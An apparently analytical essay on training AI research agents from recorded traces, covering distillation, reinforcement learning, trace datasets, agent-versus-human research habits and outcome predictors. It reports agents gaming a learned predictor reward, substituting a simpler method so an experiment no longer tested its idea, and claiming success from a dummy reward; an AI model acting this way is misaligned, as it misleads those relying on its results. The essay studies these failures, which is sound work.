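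*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) divides the work in a similar way. It trains Faraday, a model with 27 billion parameters, to direct a much larger coding agent on 310 tasks taken from 100 papers. The two together did better than the coding agent alone.

### Copying GPT-5's best attempts

*ML-AutoResearch* (Cai, Saeidi and Behl, 2026) produced far more traces by having a language model invent the tasks. GPT-5 proposed 1,000 topics, looked for a suitable public dataset for each, and wrote starting code and a scoring program. When a task failed to run, GPT-5 either repaired the code or started again. This left 555 working tasks.

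GPT-5 then attempted each task up to 256 times, which produced about 34,000 traces. Cai and colleagues trained three smaller Qwen3 models to copy roughly 17,000 of them. They chose attempts that scored well compared with others on the same task, beat the starting code, and were short enough for the smaller models to read in full.

| Model | Score on MLGym | Relative gain | Score on MLAgentBench |
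|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.911 to 0.963 | 5.7% | 0.000 to 0.101 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.892 to 0.973 | 9.1% | 0.044 to 0.215 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.929 to 0.984 | 5.9% | 0.126 to 0.420 |

In both benchmarks, an agent tries to improve machine learning code. The figures are averages over three repetitions, and the trained 8-billion-parameter model's MLGym score had a standard deviation of 0.066, nearly as large as the gain. An earlier version of the work, Cai and Behl's *AI Scientist via Synthetic Task Scaling*, reported larger MLGym gains of 9% and 12% for the two smaller models. The gains are probably real, since they appear on both benchmarks and at all three model sizes, but they are modest on MLGym.

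The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models also improved when Cai and colleagues trained them on traces from Qwen3-32B instead of GPT-5. In both cases the smaller models learned from a larger one, so the results don't show how the strongest model could improve by the same method.

The filters also remove the hardest problems. GPT-5 never beat the starting code on 195 of the 555 tasks, so a rule that keeps only improvements discards every trace from those tasks. The discarded traces might show where GPT-5's research judgment fails.

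### Reinforcement learning can narrow the search

To learn from its own attempts, a model needs a way to test its ideas. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tests them automatically. A language model describes an idea in words, a coding model turns it into changes to an existing program, and a cluster runs the experiment and returns the score.

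One problem was to improve the training of a small language model within 25 minutes, and the other was to improve a reinforcement learning method that teaches a 1.5-billion-parameter model to do mathematics. On the first problem, the system successfully ran more than 90% of the ideas from two of Anthropic's Claude models.

Si and colleagues first tried evolutionary search, which doesn't change the model that proposes ideas. In each round, they gave the model earlier ideas and their scores in the prompt and asked it for some variations on the successes and some ideas unlike anything tried before. Within ten rounds, the search raised accuracy on the mathematics problem from 48.0% to 69.4%. The best student in a Stanford course with the same assignment got 68.8%.

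On the other problem, the search cut the time needed to reach a target loss from 35.9 minutes to 19.7. The human record in the NanoGPT speedrun was 2.1 minutes. That record is a much harder standard than a course assignment because speedrun contestants build on each other's work.

Si and colleagues then used the same scores to train Qwen3-30B by reinforcement learning. The average idea improved, but the best idea did not. This is a poor result for research, where one excellent idea matters more than many slight improvements. The model settled on a few simple changes that were easy to implement, and its reasoning became shorter and its ideas less varied.

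The reward helps explain the collapse. On the language model problem, it was 1 divided by the loss. The starting code had a loss of 3.255, for a reward of 0.307, and the best idea from the search had a loss of 3.141, for a reward of 0.318. If a crashed run gets no reward, an idea that matches the best one but crashes one time in ten has an expected reward of 0.287. The model would do better by proposing a trivial change that always runs, which would get about 0.307.

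*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) bases a test question on what appears to be this experiment. It reports that ideas with longer reasoning ran successfully less often, and asks language models what the researchers should do next. Opus 4.5 treated the 90% success rate as a sign that the coding was good enough, and chose to change the training objective to reward variety or exceptional results. GPT-OSS 120B pointed to the lower success rate for complex ideas and, like the original researchers, proposed improving the coding agent, which would make ambitious ideas less likely to crash. Both changes seem worth trying.

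A loss of variety can be hard to notice in the traces. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) separately measures how much agents' recent code edits differ in wording and in what they try to achieve. It describes loops in which the agent keeps editing different lines of code but increasingly tries the same kind of thing. A company that checked only the number of traces, or how different the code looked, could pay for thousands of records of a few ideas.

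### Four other collections of traces

Other public collections differ in what the agents did and how their success was judged. *Camyla* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) released the traces of a system that designs models for medical image segmentation, such as outlining a tumour in a scan. *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (Bansal and Balaji, 2026) recorded seven language models working on questions from drug discovery, materials science, genomics and the scientific literature. *IdeaTrail* (Guo, 2026) used language models to write the steps that might have led to existing research proposals. In *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, the AI company Prime Intellect had agents compete in a version of the NanoGPT speedrun.

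| Collection | Size | Origin | Outcome labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CamylaTrace-232k | 2,865 coding sessions with 232,000 events | Recorded during two runs on 31 medical image datasets | Accuracy compared with the best of 14 standard models |
| OpenDiscoveryTrace | 558 traces | Recorded on 124 science tasks | A language model's verdict on 363 of the traces |
| IdeaTrail | 1,170 traces with a median of 134 messages | Written backwards from finished papers and proposals | Ratings of how much each step contributed, with no experimental results |
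| Prime Intellect's speedrun runs | 153 runs of up to eight days | Recorded while 18 models tried to speed up training | Training steps needed to reach a target loss, confirmed in eight repeats |

OpenDiscoveryTrace has the most detailed format. Each step has fields for the model's confidence and for what caused a change of plan, which ResearchTrails and TraceML lack. But half of the traces from its three frontier models have two steps or fewer, and only about a third contain any revision. The tasks are also not machine learning research, so the collection is more useful as a template than as training data for an AI researcher.

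CamylaTrace is much closer to the subject and has measured results. It covers 1,343 of the more than 2,700 model designs that Gao and colleagues count across both runs. In at least one of the runs, the system beat the strongest standard model on 24 of the 31 datasets. But the work is narrow, because every project involves designing a network for the same kind of task, with the same training procedure and measure of success.

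The speedrun traces contain the longest investigations. The agents started from a method that needed 3,290 training steps and knew that a better one existed, but had no internet access. The best run, by Anthropic's Fable 5, got down to 2,726 steps, compared with a human record of 2,600.

Prime Intellect found that the models proposed similar ideas but differed in how they tested them. Weaker models dropped an idea after one unlucky run or a crash they had caused. Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful idea this way. Stronger models repeated borderline experiments and retried old failures after the rest of the method had changed. One of these retests gave Opus 5 a new record.

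A developer therefore has to choose whose traces to copy. A weak agent's log can contain many real experiments with accurate scores and still demonstrate bad research judgment. The final score helps identify good logs, but it is noisy. After 24 hours of agent time, two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps, while the best results of Opus 5 and Kimi K3 were only ten steps apart.

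### Why a reconstructed trace is different evidence

Like the other collections, IdeaTrail contains searches, notes, rejected ideas and a final choice, but Guo starts with a finished proposal and generates the steps leading to it afterward. One language model, the Advisor, has access to the proposal. Another, the Generator, is given only the opening question and the work so far, and writes the next step. The Advisor rejects steps that mention the final method too soon, invent evidence or depart too far from the proposal. Searches also exclude papers published after a cutoff date.

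These precautions remove obvious hindsight, but they can't recover what happened because, as Guo points out, many different paths could lead to the same proposal. A reconstructed trace shows only a path that a language model generated as plausible, and lacks a recorded trace's evidence of what an agent did and what followed.

In the invented filtering project, a reconstruction from the paper might show the researchers reading some documents, noticing garbled text, and rejecting sorting in favour of filtering. It would almost certainly leave out the faulty script, because the paper contains no hint of it. If the reconstruction included a failed sorting experiment, the failure would be fictional, and a model trained on it would learn the Generator's guess about whether sorting works.

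The frequencies in these traces are also unreliable, so a model can't learn from them how often a promising idea fails. The Advisor steers every trace towards a proposal that people had already selected. In 482 cases the Generator settled on a somewhat different idea, and Guo kept the trace but ended it there.

Reconstructed traces may still be good training data, as reconstructed reasoning was for Wang and colleagues. They can teach a model to check sources before choosing an idea, or to compare several options, but they are a poor guide to which option will succeed.

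Many datasets mix recorded material with material that was written or edited afterwards. ResearchTrails contains real code changes, but a language model wrote the descriptions of the decisions. Lu and colleagues used real ideas with real scores but edited the reasoning. A dataset should therefore state which parts come from a log and which a model added afterwards, so that developers can decide how much to trust each part.

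### What does a trace cost?

Recording an agent's work costs almost nothing compared with doing the work, so most of the cost of a trace comes from its experiments. The table gives rough figures that exclude the cost of running the agents. Because the processors differ in speed, only large differences between the figures are meaningful.

| Work recorded | Calculation | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| One CamylaTrace coding session | 28 days × 24 hours × 8 processors ÷ 2,865 sessions | 1.9 |
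| One Scientist World attempt | 5.4 hours × at most 2 processors | Up to 11 |
| One speedrun run lasting a day | 24 hours × 8 processors | 192 |
| One speedrun run lasting eight days | 192 hours × 8 processors | 1,536 |
| Main training run of OPT-175B | 62 days × 24 hours × about 1,000 processors, running 55% of the time | About 800,000 |

The OPT-175B run produced one logbook. With the same amount of computing, a laboratory could record more than 70,000 attempts in Scientist World, or about 520 eight-day speedrun runs.

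Researchers rarely test an idea at full size, so a fairer comparison uses smaller experiments. Suppose a company wants 1,000 traces of research on large models, with 25 experiments in each, and each experiment needs 1% of the computing used to train OPT-175B. The total would be 200 million GPU-hours, or 83 days on 100,000 GPUs. The same GPUs could provide the computing for 1,000 Scientist World attempts in under seven minutes.

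Agents therefore need little compute to record research in which a small experiment gives a quick answer, such as adjusting a training algorithm, comparing designs for a small network or fine-tuning an existing model. They would need far more to record how researchers find out whether a gain holds at a hundred times the size, or what causes a fault that appears only after three weeks of training. Prime Intellect is unsure whether methods from its speedrun would help in real model training.

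Agents could still learn from large runs that a company was going to pay for anyway. OpenAI's agents already help monitor training runs, and saving their observations, suggestions and actions would add little to the cost. But these traces would accumulate only as fast as the company trains large models, and the selective labels problem would remain.

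## How do the agents' records differ from human ones?

Agents can easily record their work, but a model trained on the recordings also learns the agents' habits. Comparing agents with people who worked on the same problems shows what those habits are. Yan and colleagues made this comparison for seven of the Kaggle competitions in TraceML, using 430 human histories and 207 agent histories.

The agents were two programs running on the same small language model, GPT-5.4-mini. Codex repeatedly edited and ran its code in a single sequence, while MLEvolve built a tree of solutions and developed several branches at once. Each branch counts as a history, so the 207 histories come from only 31 runs. Most comparisons of behaviour use 13 of those runs, ten by Codex and three by MLEvolve, each with a 12-hour limit.

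### Pivots and returns

Both agents concentrated on a few kinds of work. About 20% of Codex's changes involved ensembling (combining the predictions of several models), compared with 6% of people's. Most of Codex's ensembling changes only adjusted the weights of existing models, whereas the higher-ranked people more often added a new model. MLEvolve made 38% of its changes to the model and its training settings, compared with 22% for people.

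Only 1.5% of Codex's steps contain an edit that explicitly fixes an error, compared with 11.1% of human steps. Part of this gap may come from how versions are counted. Codex gets a new version only when its code produces a submission, so it can fix a crash without the fix being recorded. But when Yan and colleagues counted only the human versions that had scores, a related gap, in steps labelled as debugging, narrowed only from 11 percentage points to eight.

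A pivot here means an edit that changes the main model, the data representation, the objective or the validation method. In the competition to predict how difficult a text is, switching to a different pretrained language model would be a pivot, but training the same one for longer would not.

A return is a version of a project that is more like an earlier version than like the one just before it. In the invented filtering project, the researchers would have made a return if they had tried sorting again after deleting the garbled documents, to see whether order matters once the text is clean.

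| | Humans | Codex | MLEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps that are pivots | 25% | 9% | 58% |
| Eligible versions that are returns | 9.1% (higher-ranked group) | 1 of 658 | 0 of 344 |
| Drops in score that the run later made up | 79% (higher-ranked group) | 89% | 41% |

The 9% pivot rate for Codex is unreliable. An appendix gives a rate of 2.8% when all of Codex's steps are pooled, and more than half the steps were pivots in two runs that had only seven and eight steps. Both rates are well below the human rate.

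MLEvolve pivoted more than twice as often as people, but afterward its scores fell about as often as they rose. Yan and colleagues gave each of the three steps after a pivot +1 if the score improved and −1 if it fell. People averaged +0.089 and MLEvolve −0.008.

At the human rate, Codex would have returned to an earlier version about 60 times and MLEvolve about 31. In the higher-ranked human group, 78% of such returns ended with a better score than the earlier version had. Codex was good at regaining a lost score, but it did this by adjusting its current approach instead of reopening an old one.

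MLEvolve's zero is weak evidence that it never returned to earlier solutions, because the dataset treats each branch of a tree search as a separate history. When the search goes back to an old solution and tries something new, it starts a new branch, so the dataset would not count the return. Codex had no tree structure and kept no record of branches, which is why Yan and colleagues think a searchable memory of earlier attempts might help it more than a better model would.

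A better model might help too. The stronger models in Prime Intellect's speedrun did reopen abandoned work.

The comparison has other limits. The human histories typically span about three weeks, compared with 12 hours for the agents, and people also experimented privately. The agents could check their score as often as they liked, which may have encouraged Codex to keep adjusting its submission.

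### Advice from human practice

Yan and colleagues then turned the differences into a planning prompt of about 1,000 tokens and gave it to Codex. The prompt recommends starting with a small working solution, combining several models early and not repeating the same kind of adjustment. It also recommends cross-validation, which tests a method several times, each time on a different part of the data held out from training. Every 30 minutes, a reminder made Codex check its work against seven questions.

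With the prompt, Codex scored better in five of the seven competitions, and in the other two the difference was within the noise. This tests human histories more directly than predicting a researcher's next decision does, because it measures performance on the task itself. But two of the gains were very large and started from scores close to guessing. In one competition, the score rose from 0.545 to 0.877 on a measure where guessing gets 0.5, and in another it rose from 0.023 to 0.781. In those two, the prompt seems to have prevented a failed run, which is useful but different from improving a competent one.

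The design leaves some doubt about the cause, partly because each competition had only one run without the prompt. Yan and colleagues write that reminders without the planning advice did no better than no prompt, but their table of scores shows gains in three competitions. The full prompt still did clearly better than the reminders in those three, so the advice appears to matter. But many Kaggle guides contain the same advice, and without testing a prompt written from one, we can't tell whether producing it required thousands of histories.

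The prompt changed some habits and not others:

- Codex adjusted the weights of existing models about a fifth as often, and made many more small edits early on.
- It stopped validating on a single fixed portion of the data, which the prompt forbids. The best human entrants still did this in about a quarter of their versions, so Codex overshot.
- It used cross-validation no more than before, because it already used it at least as often as people did.
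- It became less varied in its work. The main type of work changed on 2.2% of steps, down from 7.1% in earlier runs, while every human group changed on 13% or 14%.

Codex failed to cycle between types of work as the prompt told it to, and this is the habit that most resembles research judgment. A list of good practices can't easily convey when to switch. Training on whole research histories might teach a model this, though nobody has shown that it does.

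### Two papers that their reviewers rejected

Every Kaggle entrant has a score to aim for, which many research projects lack. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of agents without one. Researchers who had submitted two unpublished papers to NeurIPS supplied the central research question of each, and an agent wrote its own paper on each question. The same researchers then reviewed the agent's papers. Because the original papers were not yet public, the agent could not have looked up the answers or learned them in training.

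One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how developers can control them. The other was about how to detect shifts in the data given to a model that works with tables. The agent used Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and had six days, including a one-day extension. Its budget was $3,000 for model use, plus additional money for GPUs.

The agent did all the engineering. It repaired broken machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Nine of the 11 colleagues who answered beforehand had predicted that it would get stuck on errors it couldn't fix. But the original authors gave the papers a 2 and a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

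The first ideas were not the problem. Both reviewers found the early hypotheses similar to their own. The agent went wrong in judging what its experiments had shown and what to do next:

- **Trusting a result too soon.** For the persona question, it planned to compare three methods over about 42 hours. It tested the first, saw some basic positive results and ended the comparison after five hours.
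- **Giving up on too little evidence.** For the question about shifting data, it tried six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, mostly using artificial shifts. It then argued that no detector of this kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap".
- **Failing to start again.** AI reviewers criticised the drafts through about 15 rounds of revision, and raised many of the points that the human experts made later. The agent responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims.
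- **Stopping early.** It declared one paper finished seven hours before the deadline, although its own reviewer had just rejected it. Both projects used less than half of the money for model use.

Yan and colleagues found a similar pattern in Codex. Both agents made local repairs but rarely reconsidered the larger choice behind them, though they used different models and worked on very different tasks.

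Kirgis and colleagues found similar failures when they repeated the question about shifting data with a second agent, GPT-5.6 Sol in its own Codex software. It found a realistic dataset, which was an improvement, but its experiments were again too small and its paper offered nothing new. It also managed its budget badly, but in the opposite way, spending all $3,000 in just over two days.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by two members of the team, reports that they spent over a hundred hours on the logs. The account of how the agents failed is therefore more informative than the two scores. But two questions is a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The agent had to submit a paper and could not report that it had no answer, which may have led it to draw a sweeping negative conclusion. Some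 of the core team, as they acknowledge, are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit.

The results will date quickly. OpenAI estimates that agents completed 35% of its internal research tasks of four to eight hours on their own in October 2026, up from 13% in March. The estimate is the company's own, and the tasks are far shorter than a six-day project, but the increase suggests that traces recorded a few months apart may show quite different levels of skill.

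An earlier case study, *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026), reports some cruder failures. It describes four attempts to take an idea to a finished paper using models from 2025. Three failed, and the fourth led to a paper at Agents4Science, a conference that required an AI as first author and accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions.

In one failed attempt, an agent was testing the idea of combining a model of an environment with a method that plans by searching through possible actions. Training was slow, and the agent hit time limits after 1% of the steps. It treated the delay as a fault and replaced the planning method with a simpler one, so the experiment no longer tested the idea. In another case, an agent claimed that zero error confirmed a hypothesis, although the experiment had used only a dummy reward. People decided to end most of the failed experiments, so even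 this record contains few examples of an agent knowing when to stop.

Trehan and Chopra trace some of this overconfidence to missing records. They cite the mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who worked on open problems with GPT-5 Pro and found it too confident in existing methods. Sawhney and Sellke were not surprised, because mathematical papers rarely discuss why a more obvious strategy fails. A model trained only on those papers has had few examples of good methods failing. This explanation is plausible, but nobody in the study tested it.

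### Can training improve on a weak agent?

A model trained to copy all of these traces would learn to reject an idea after a small test and to answer criticism with caveats. Training on more traces from the same agents would only reinforce those habits.

The usual reply is that developers can train only on the successful traces. Suppose an agent that gets a disappointing result drops the idea nine times in ten and repeats the experiment one time in ten. Its projects succeed 40% of the time when it repeats the experiment and 10% of the time when it drops the idea. Then 31% of the successful traces will contain a repeat (0.04 ÷ 0.13), so a model trained on them will repeat experiments about three times as often as the old one. If developers collect and filter traces from the new model, the share rises to 64%, and another round raises it to 88%. Reinforcement learning also reinforces behavior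 that leads to success, and neither method needs records from a better researcher.

The calculation depends on a score that separates good projects from bad ones. If both kinds passed equally often, the share of repeats would stay at 10% however many times the developers filtered. For open-ended research, the most obvious score that is easy to obtain is an AI reviewer's. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agent's own reviewer never accepted a draft. It was right to reject them because both papers were bad, but this doesn't show whether it would have accepted a good one. Another AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, so a filter based on it would have kept them.

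Scientist World had a better score, which came from hidden tests, and training on it improved a small model's ideas. Its tasks differ in almost every respect from those in the two rejected papers, which may explain why the results seem to conflict.

| | Scientist World, "innovate" mode | Kirgis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The agent receives | A defined problem, with data and rules | A research question |
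| Feedback during the work | A visible test score | AI reviews, and whatever experiments the agent designs |
| Time | 5.4 hours on average, over all attempts | Six days |
| Standard for success | Beating an AI's reproduction of the paper's method | Acceptance at a leading conference |
| Result | Success in 74% of attempts | Two rejections |

The test in Scientist World defined what counted as evidence, so the agent did not have to decide that itself. The training also covered only proposing ideas, which the agent in the study by Kirgis and colleagues did fairly well. Both results could therefore be right. Agents may be able to learn from scored traces how to propose better ideas, but learn little from them about when to doubt a result or start again.

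Filtering also can't select a habit that never appears. It could make repeated experiments common because the invented agent sometimes repeated one, but Codex made only one return in 658 versions, and even that may be a chance resemblance. A developer would need very many runs to find enough useful returns to train on, while the human histories of the same seven competitions already contain 937 returns.

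## Can research logs make up for a weak reward signal?

Logs of human research contain habits that agents seldom show, such as returning to an abandoned idea. A model trained to imitate these logs would sometimes do the same, and reinforcement learning could then reward the times when it helped. A model can also use logs to learn to predict which experiments will work, or learn from the recorded choices and outcomes without running new experiments. All of these uses still need some rewards, though fewer than ordinary reinforcement learning does.

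### Learning Minecraft from videos

The clearest case of logs giving reinforcement learning a head start comes from the video game *Minecraft*. Players begin with nothing, chop down trees, make simple wooden tools, and use them to mine materials for better ones. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained a model to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of starting. Good players usually need more than 20 minutes, or about 24,000 actions.

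Reinforcement learning from scratch has almost no chance of getting even one log from a tree in Minecraft. The model uses the mouse and keyboard as a person would, choosing an action 20 times a second, and has to hold down the attack button for 60 steps in a row to get the log. If it pressed or released the button at random at each step, it would succeed about once in a billion billion tries. It gets no reward until it succeeds, so it has nothing to learn from.

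The internet has plenty of videos of people playing *Minecraft*, but they don't show which keys the players pressed. OpenAI worked around this in five steps:

1. It paid contractors to play while software recorded their keys and mouse movements, and used 1,962 hours of these recordings.
2. It trained a model to infer each action from the video before and after it. This model got 90.6% of keypresses right.
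3. It collected about 270,000 hours of online video, kept roughly 70,000 suitable hours, and had the model label the actions.
4. It trained a second model by behaviour cloning to predict the player's next action from the earlier video alone.
5. It improved this second model by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each item on the way to the pickaxe.

The labelling model had an easier task than the cloned model because its input included what happened next. If a block breaks, the player was probably pressing attack. Baker and colleagues found that about 100 hours of recordings would have been enough to train the labelling model.

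The cloned model played poorly, making 0.19 crafting tables an hour compared with 5.44 for the contractors. But it sometimes did useful things, which reinforcement learning could reward.

| Starting point for reinforcement learning | Result |
|---|---|
| Random behaviour | Never reliably collected logs |
| Model cloned from 70,000 hours of video | Mined iron ore and made furnaces, but never smelted iron |
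| The same model, cloned further on videos of the early game | Iron pickaxe in over 80% of games, diamonds in almost 20%, diamond pickaxe in 2.5% |

Human players given the same goal and time limit got an iron pickaxe in 57% of games, diamonds in 15% and a diamond pickaxe in 12%.

The middle row shows a limit of this method. Baker and colleagues think the model got stuck because its chance of smelting iron was too low even when it had the materials. A cloned model therefore needs at least a small chance of taking each necessary step. It also has to keep skills it can't use yet. When the team removed a penalty for drifting from the cloned behaviour, the model stopped at wooden items, probably because it forgot the later skills while learning to chop trees.

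The reward signal was strong. OpenAI assigned a value to every item in the sequence, the game checked instantly whether the model had each item, and training used about 1.3 million ten-minute games, or about 25 years of play. Research has no agreed list of milestones to reward, and running 1.3 million research projects isn't feasible.

A program has also learned to collect diamonds without demonstrations or any other human data, though with simplified controls (Hafner et al., 2023, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*). It learned to predict how the game would respond to its actions and practised on those predictions.

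No published study appears to have applied the full *Minecraft* method to research, which would mean cloning human histories and then rewarding the model for the results of new experiments. Scientist World came fairly close, but its model copied agents instead of humans and then learned from scores already in the log. Human histories are also harder to label than videos, because later commits seldom show a researcher's reasons.

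### From 10,000 attempts to 100

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average, so a head start that raises p reduces the number of attempts needed.

Suppose a project needs four good decisions in a row, and an untrained model makes each one 10% of the time. It succeeds on average once in 10,000 attempts. If copying researchers raises the chance of each good decision to about 32%, the model succeeds about once in 100 attempts (0.32⁴ ≈ 0.01), even though it still gets most decisions wrong.

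Whether 100 attempts is practical depends on how much time and compute each one takes. If an attempt takes a minute, the wait for the first success falls from a week to under two hours. If it occupies a cluster of machines for three days, the wait falls from 82 years to ten months, and reinforcement learning needs many more successes than one.

A higher success rate also makes a noisy reward more informative. Suppose the test passes every real success but also 1% of failures. In 10,000 attempts, the untrained model would have one real success and about 100 false ones, so 99% of its rewards would be wrong. The copy would have about 100 real successes and 99 false ones, so about half of its rewards would still be wrong, but that is enough to learn from.

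This benefit disappears if the test doesn't detect the mistakes the model learned from researchers. For example, a model that has learned to compare new methods with weak baselines will also produce more false successes, and a test that doesn't check the baselines will reward those false successes.

### Predicting which idea will work

A developer can also try to screen out bad attempts before running them. Researchers already forecast some results by extrapolating numerically from a series of smaller models or from the first part of a training run, as *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) explains. But both methods need runs of the same kind, so they can't assess an idea that nobody has tried, whereas a language model can at least read a description of it.

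Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave a model two ideas with the same goal, such as two ways of getting past a chatbot's safety training, and asked it which would score better on more benchmarks. They took the ideas and results from conference papers. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 such pairs and let it search for older papers, then tested it on 1,585 pairs in which at least one idea was newer than the model's knowledge. It was right 77% of the time, up from about 52% before training. Other leading models of the time, given the same search tool, did no better than guessing.

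The comparison with people used a harder set of 45 pairs about language models. Five researchers with relevant experience judged each pair, and their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, compared with 64.4% for the trained system. When Wen and colleagues instead used the best researcher on each topic, chosen after seeing the answers, the human score rose to 60.0%. The difference between 27 correct answers for these researchers and 29 for the system is too small to show that the system beats the best experts.

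The most important test used unpublished ideas, because the system couldn't have seen their results. Researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each of 35 ideas, about half of them written by an AI. Wen and colleagues paired the ideas with their baselines and removed ties. The system picked the better of the two in 21 of the remaining 33 cases (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve. The result also doesn't rule out that the system simply favored baselines, which would work well if most new ideas fail.

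Wen and colleagues checked whether the system relied on superficial features, such as length or complicated mathematics. They used a language model to suggest 289 features that might distinguish the ideas the system picked. The system's accuracy averaged 81.3% on pairs where a feature pointed to the winner and 68.5% on pairs where it didn't, so these features can explain only part of its success.

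A less visible problem is that the training answers come from published results. If researchers tune their own method and neglect the rival, their paper reports a win and the system learns it as a fact. The system may therefore learn which method a paper will report as better, which is not always the better method.

### Predictions from records of past experiments

More recent predictors use records of real experiments, including those that didn't help. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* collected 2,653 such records, which took 171,862 GPU-hours to produce, or about 65 GPU-hours each. The researchers put the records in a language model's prompt and asked it to predict the effects of changes it hadn't seen. Its average score rose from 0.51 without the records to 0.77 with them, where 1 is a perfect ranking of the changes and 0 is a ranking unrelated to the results.

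In one setting, the researchers compared how well 13 language models ranked the changes. The weakest model with records scored 0.64, slightly better than the strongest model without them (0.62). This is some of the best evidence that recorded experiments contain information a model can't work out by itself. Better predictions also led to better research, but the improvement was smaller. When the model chose 24 experiments over eight rounds, starting with records raised the best gain it found by 15.8%.

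Records from a different setup also helped, but they can mislead. In one case, a simple predictor that looks for similar past experiments forecast that a new variant of an optimizer would help, because similar changes had mostly helped elsewhere. But the model already used a good version of that optimizer, and the change made it worse. A log that omits the starting setup would make this mistake hard to avoid.

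Current models can predict some results without any records. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five models to predict the effects of 269 changes to Kaggle solutions. The best, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, was right 82% of the time about whether the score would rise or fall, and its predictions accounted for about half the variation in the results. Under a simple statistical model, choosing the idea that Opus 5.5 ranks highest from a large set would achieve about 70% of the gain from the best idea.

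Prediction would probably be harder in real use, because an agent choosing between its own ideas has to compare changes that are all meant to help. In the study, half of the changes were requested to make the score worse, so that the results would be spread evenly. Bansal and colleagues conclude that predictions can help decide which experiments to run first but can't yet replace running them.

Developers can also train a predictor on the records instead of putting them in the prompt. *MLE-World* (2026) trained one on records of machine learning programs and their outputs. The predictor was more accurate than two much larger models that had only been prompted, and used between 13 and 1,061 times less processor time. An agent can therefore use it to screen many ideas before running any.

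### When training exploits the predictor

A predictor that is good enough for choosing between a few ideas may be a bad reward for training, because the harder a model searches for high predictions, the more error inflates the ones it finds. Suppose a model proposes ten ideas, none of which has any effect, and the predictor's errors have a standard deviation of one point. The idea with the highest predicted gain will look about 1.5 points better than doing nothing. If the model proposes 1,000 such ideas, the top one will look about 3.2 points better.

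Reinforcement learning makes this worse because it also changes which ideas the model proposes. If the predictor overrates one kind of change, training rewards that kind, so the model proposes it more often.

In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model proposed changes to the training of small language models, and GPT-6 Sol, a larger OpenAI model, predicted the gains using records of 100 real experiments. Early in the Qwen model's training, GPT-6 Sol ranked pairs of proposals correctly 72% of the time. By the end, its accuracy had fallen to 37%, below the 50% expected by chance, because the Qwen model had learned to make the kinds of proposals that GPT-6 Sol misjudged.

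One of these was an optimizer change for a model called NanoChat. The predictor forecast a clear improvement, but the change made performance worse. Proposals for this change rose from 30% to 79% of all proposals for NanoChat.

To fix this, the researchers ran the proposals that the predictor rated highest at three points in training and added the results to the predictor's records. The optimizer change then fell to 8% of the NanoChat proposals, and the predictor still ordered more than 60% of pairs correctly. Testing the highest-rated proposals worked much better than testing random ones, presumably because overestimating those proposals does the most damage.

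Predicting rewards still made training much less expensive. Training used predictions for about 24,600 proposals, and the whole project ran only 200 real experiments, half of them before training began. The project cost about $56,000, including training. The paper estimates that a similar training run with a real experiment for every proposal would cost over $16 million.

The trained model's proposals then did better in real experiments than GPT-6 Sol's. A version with 200 records from the start and no further testing did nearly as well after 96 training steps, though its predictor would probably have become less reliable if training had continued. Logs can replace most of the experiments, but the developer has to keep running a few new ones and can't choose them in advance, because they depend on what the model has learned to propose.

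### Learning from a fixed log

Offline reinforcement learning needs no new experiments for training, but the better policy may involve choices that the people in the log rarely made.

A standard way to estimate how well a new policy would have done is to reweight the log:

V(π) ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ [π(aᵢ | hᵢ) / μ(aᵢ | hᵢ)] Rᵢ

Here n is the number of recorded decisions, hᵢ is what the researcher knew at decision i, aᵢ is what she chose, and Rᵢ is the outcome. The new policy would make that choice with probability π, and the researchers in the log made it with probability μ. A choice that was rare in the log but common under the new policy gets a large weight.

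Suppose a log contains 200 disappointing first results. The researchers dropped the idea 190 times and repeated the run 10 times, and four of the repeats revealed a real gain. To estimate how often a policy that always repeats would find a gain, we weight each repeat by 20, because the researchers repeated one run in 20. The estimate is (20 × 4) / 200, or 40%. It is based on only ten repeats, so the margin of error is about 30 points either way. If the researchers had never repeated a run, the log could not provide an estimate.

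The formula also assumes that the log contains everything that influenced which runs the researchers repeated. If they repeated only the runs that looked promising on a chart nobody saved, 40% is too high for the runs they didn't repeat.

Logs of long projects need to contain far more variety in the researchers' choices. If a better policy differs from the researchers' habits at three points, and they made the better choice one time in 20 at each, only about one project in 8,000 would contain all three better choices. ResearchTrails has only 599 projects. Offline methods can do better by learning about each decision separately, but then they have to assume that the good choices still work in combination.

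Agent traces have an advantage over human research logs here, because a developer can save the probability the model gave each action and can make the model sometimes choose at random. Nobody can recover the probability that a researcher would have taken a given action, such as repeating a run.

Offline reinforcement learning also needs more trustworthy outcomes than behaviour cloning does. A model trained to imitate the researchers whose papers McGreivy and Hakim checked would use weak baselines about as often as those researchers did. A model trained by offline reinforcement learning with "beat the baseline" as the reward would use them more often, because weak baselines lead to wins in the log.

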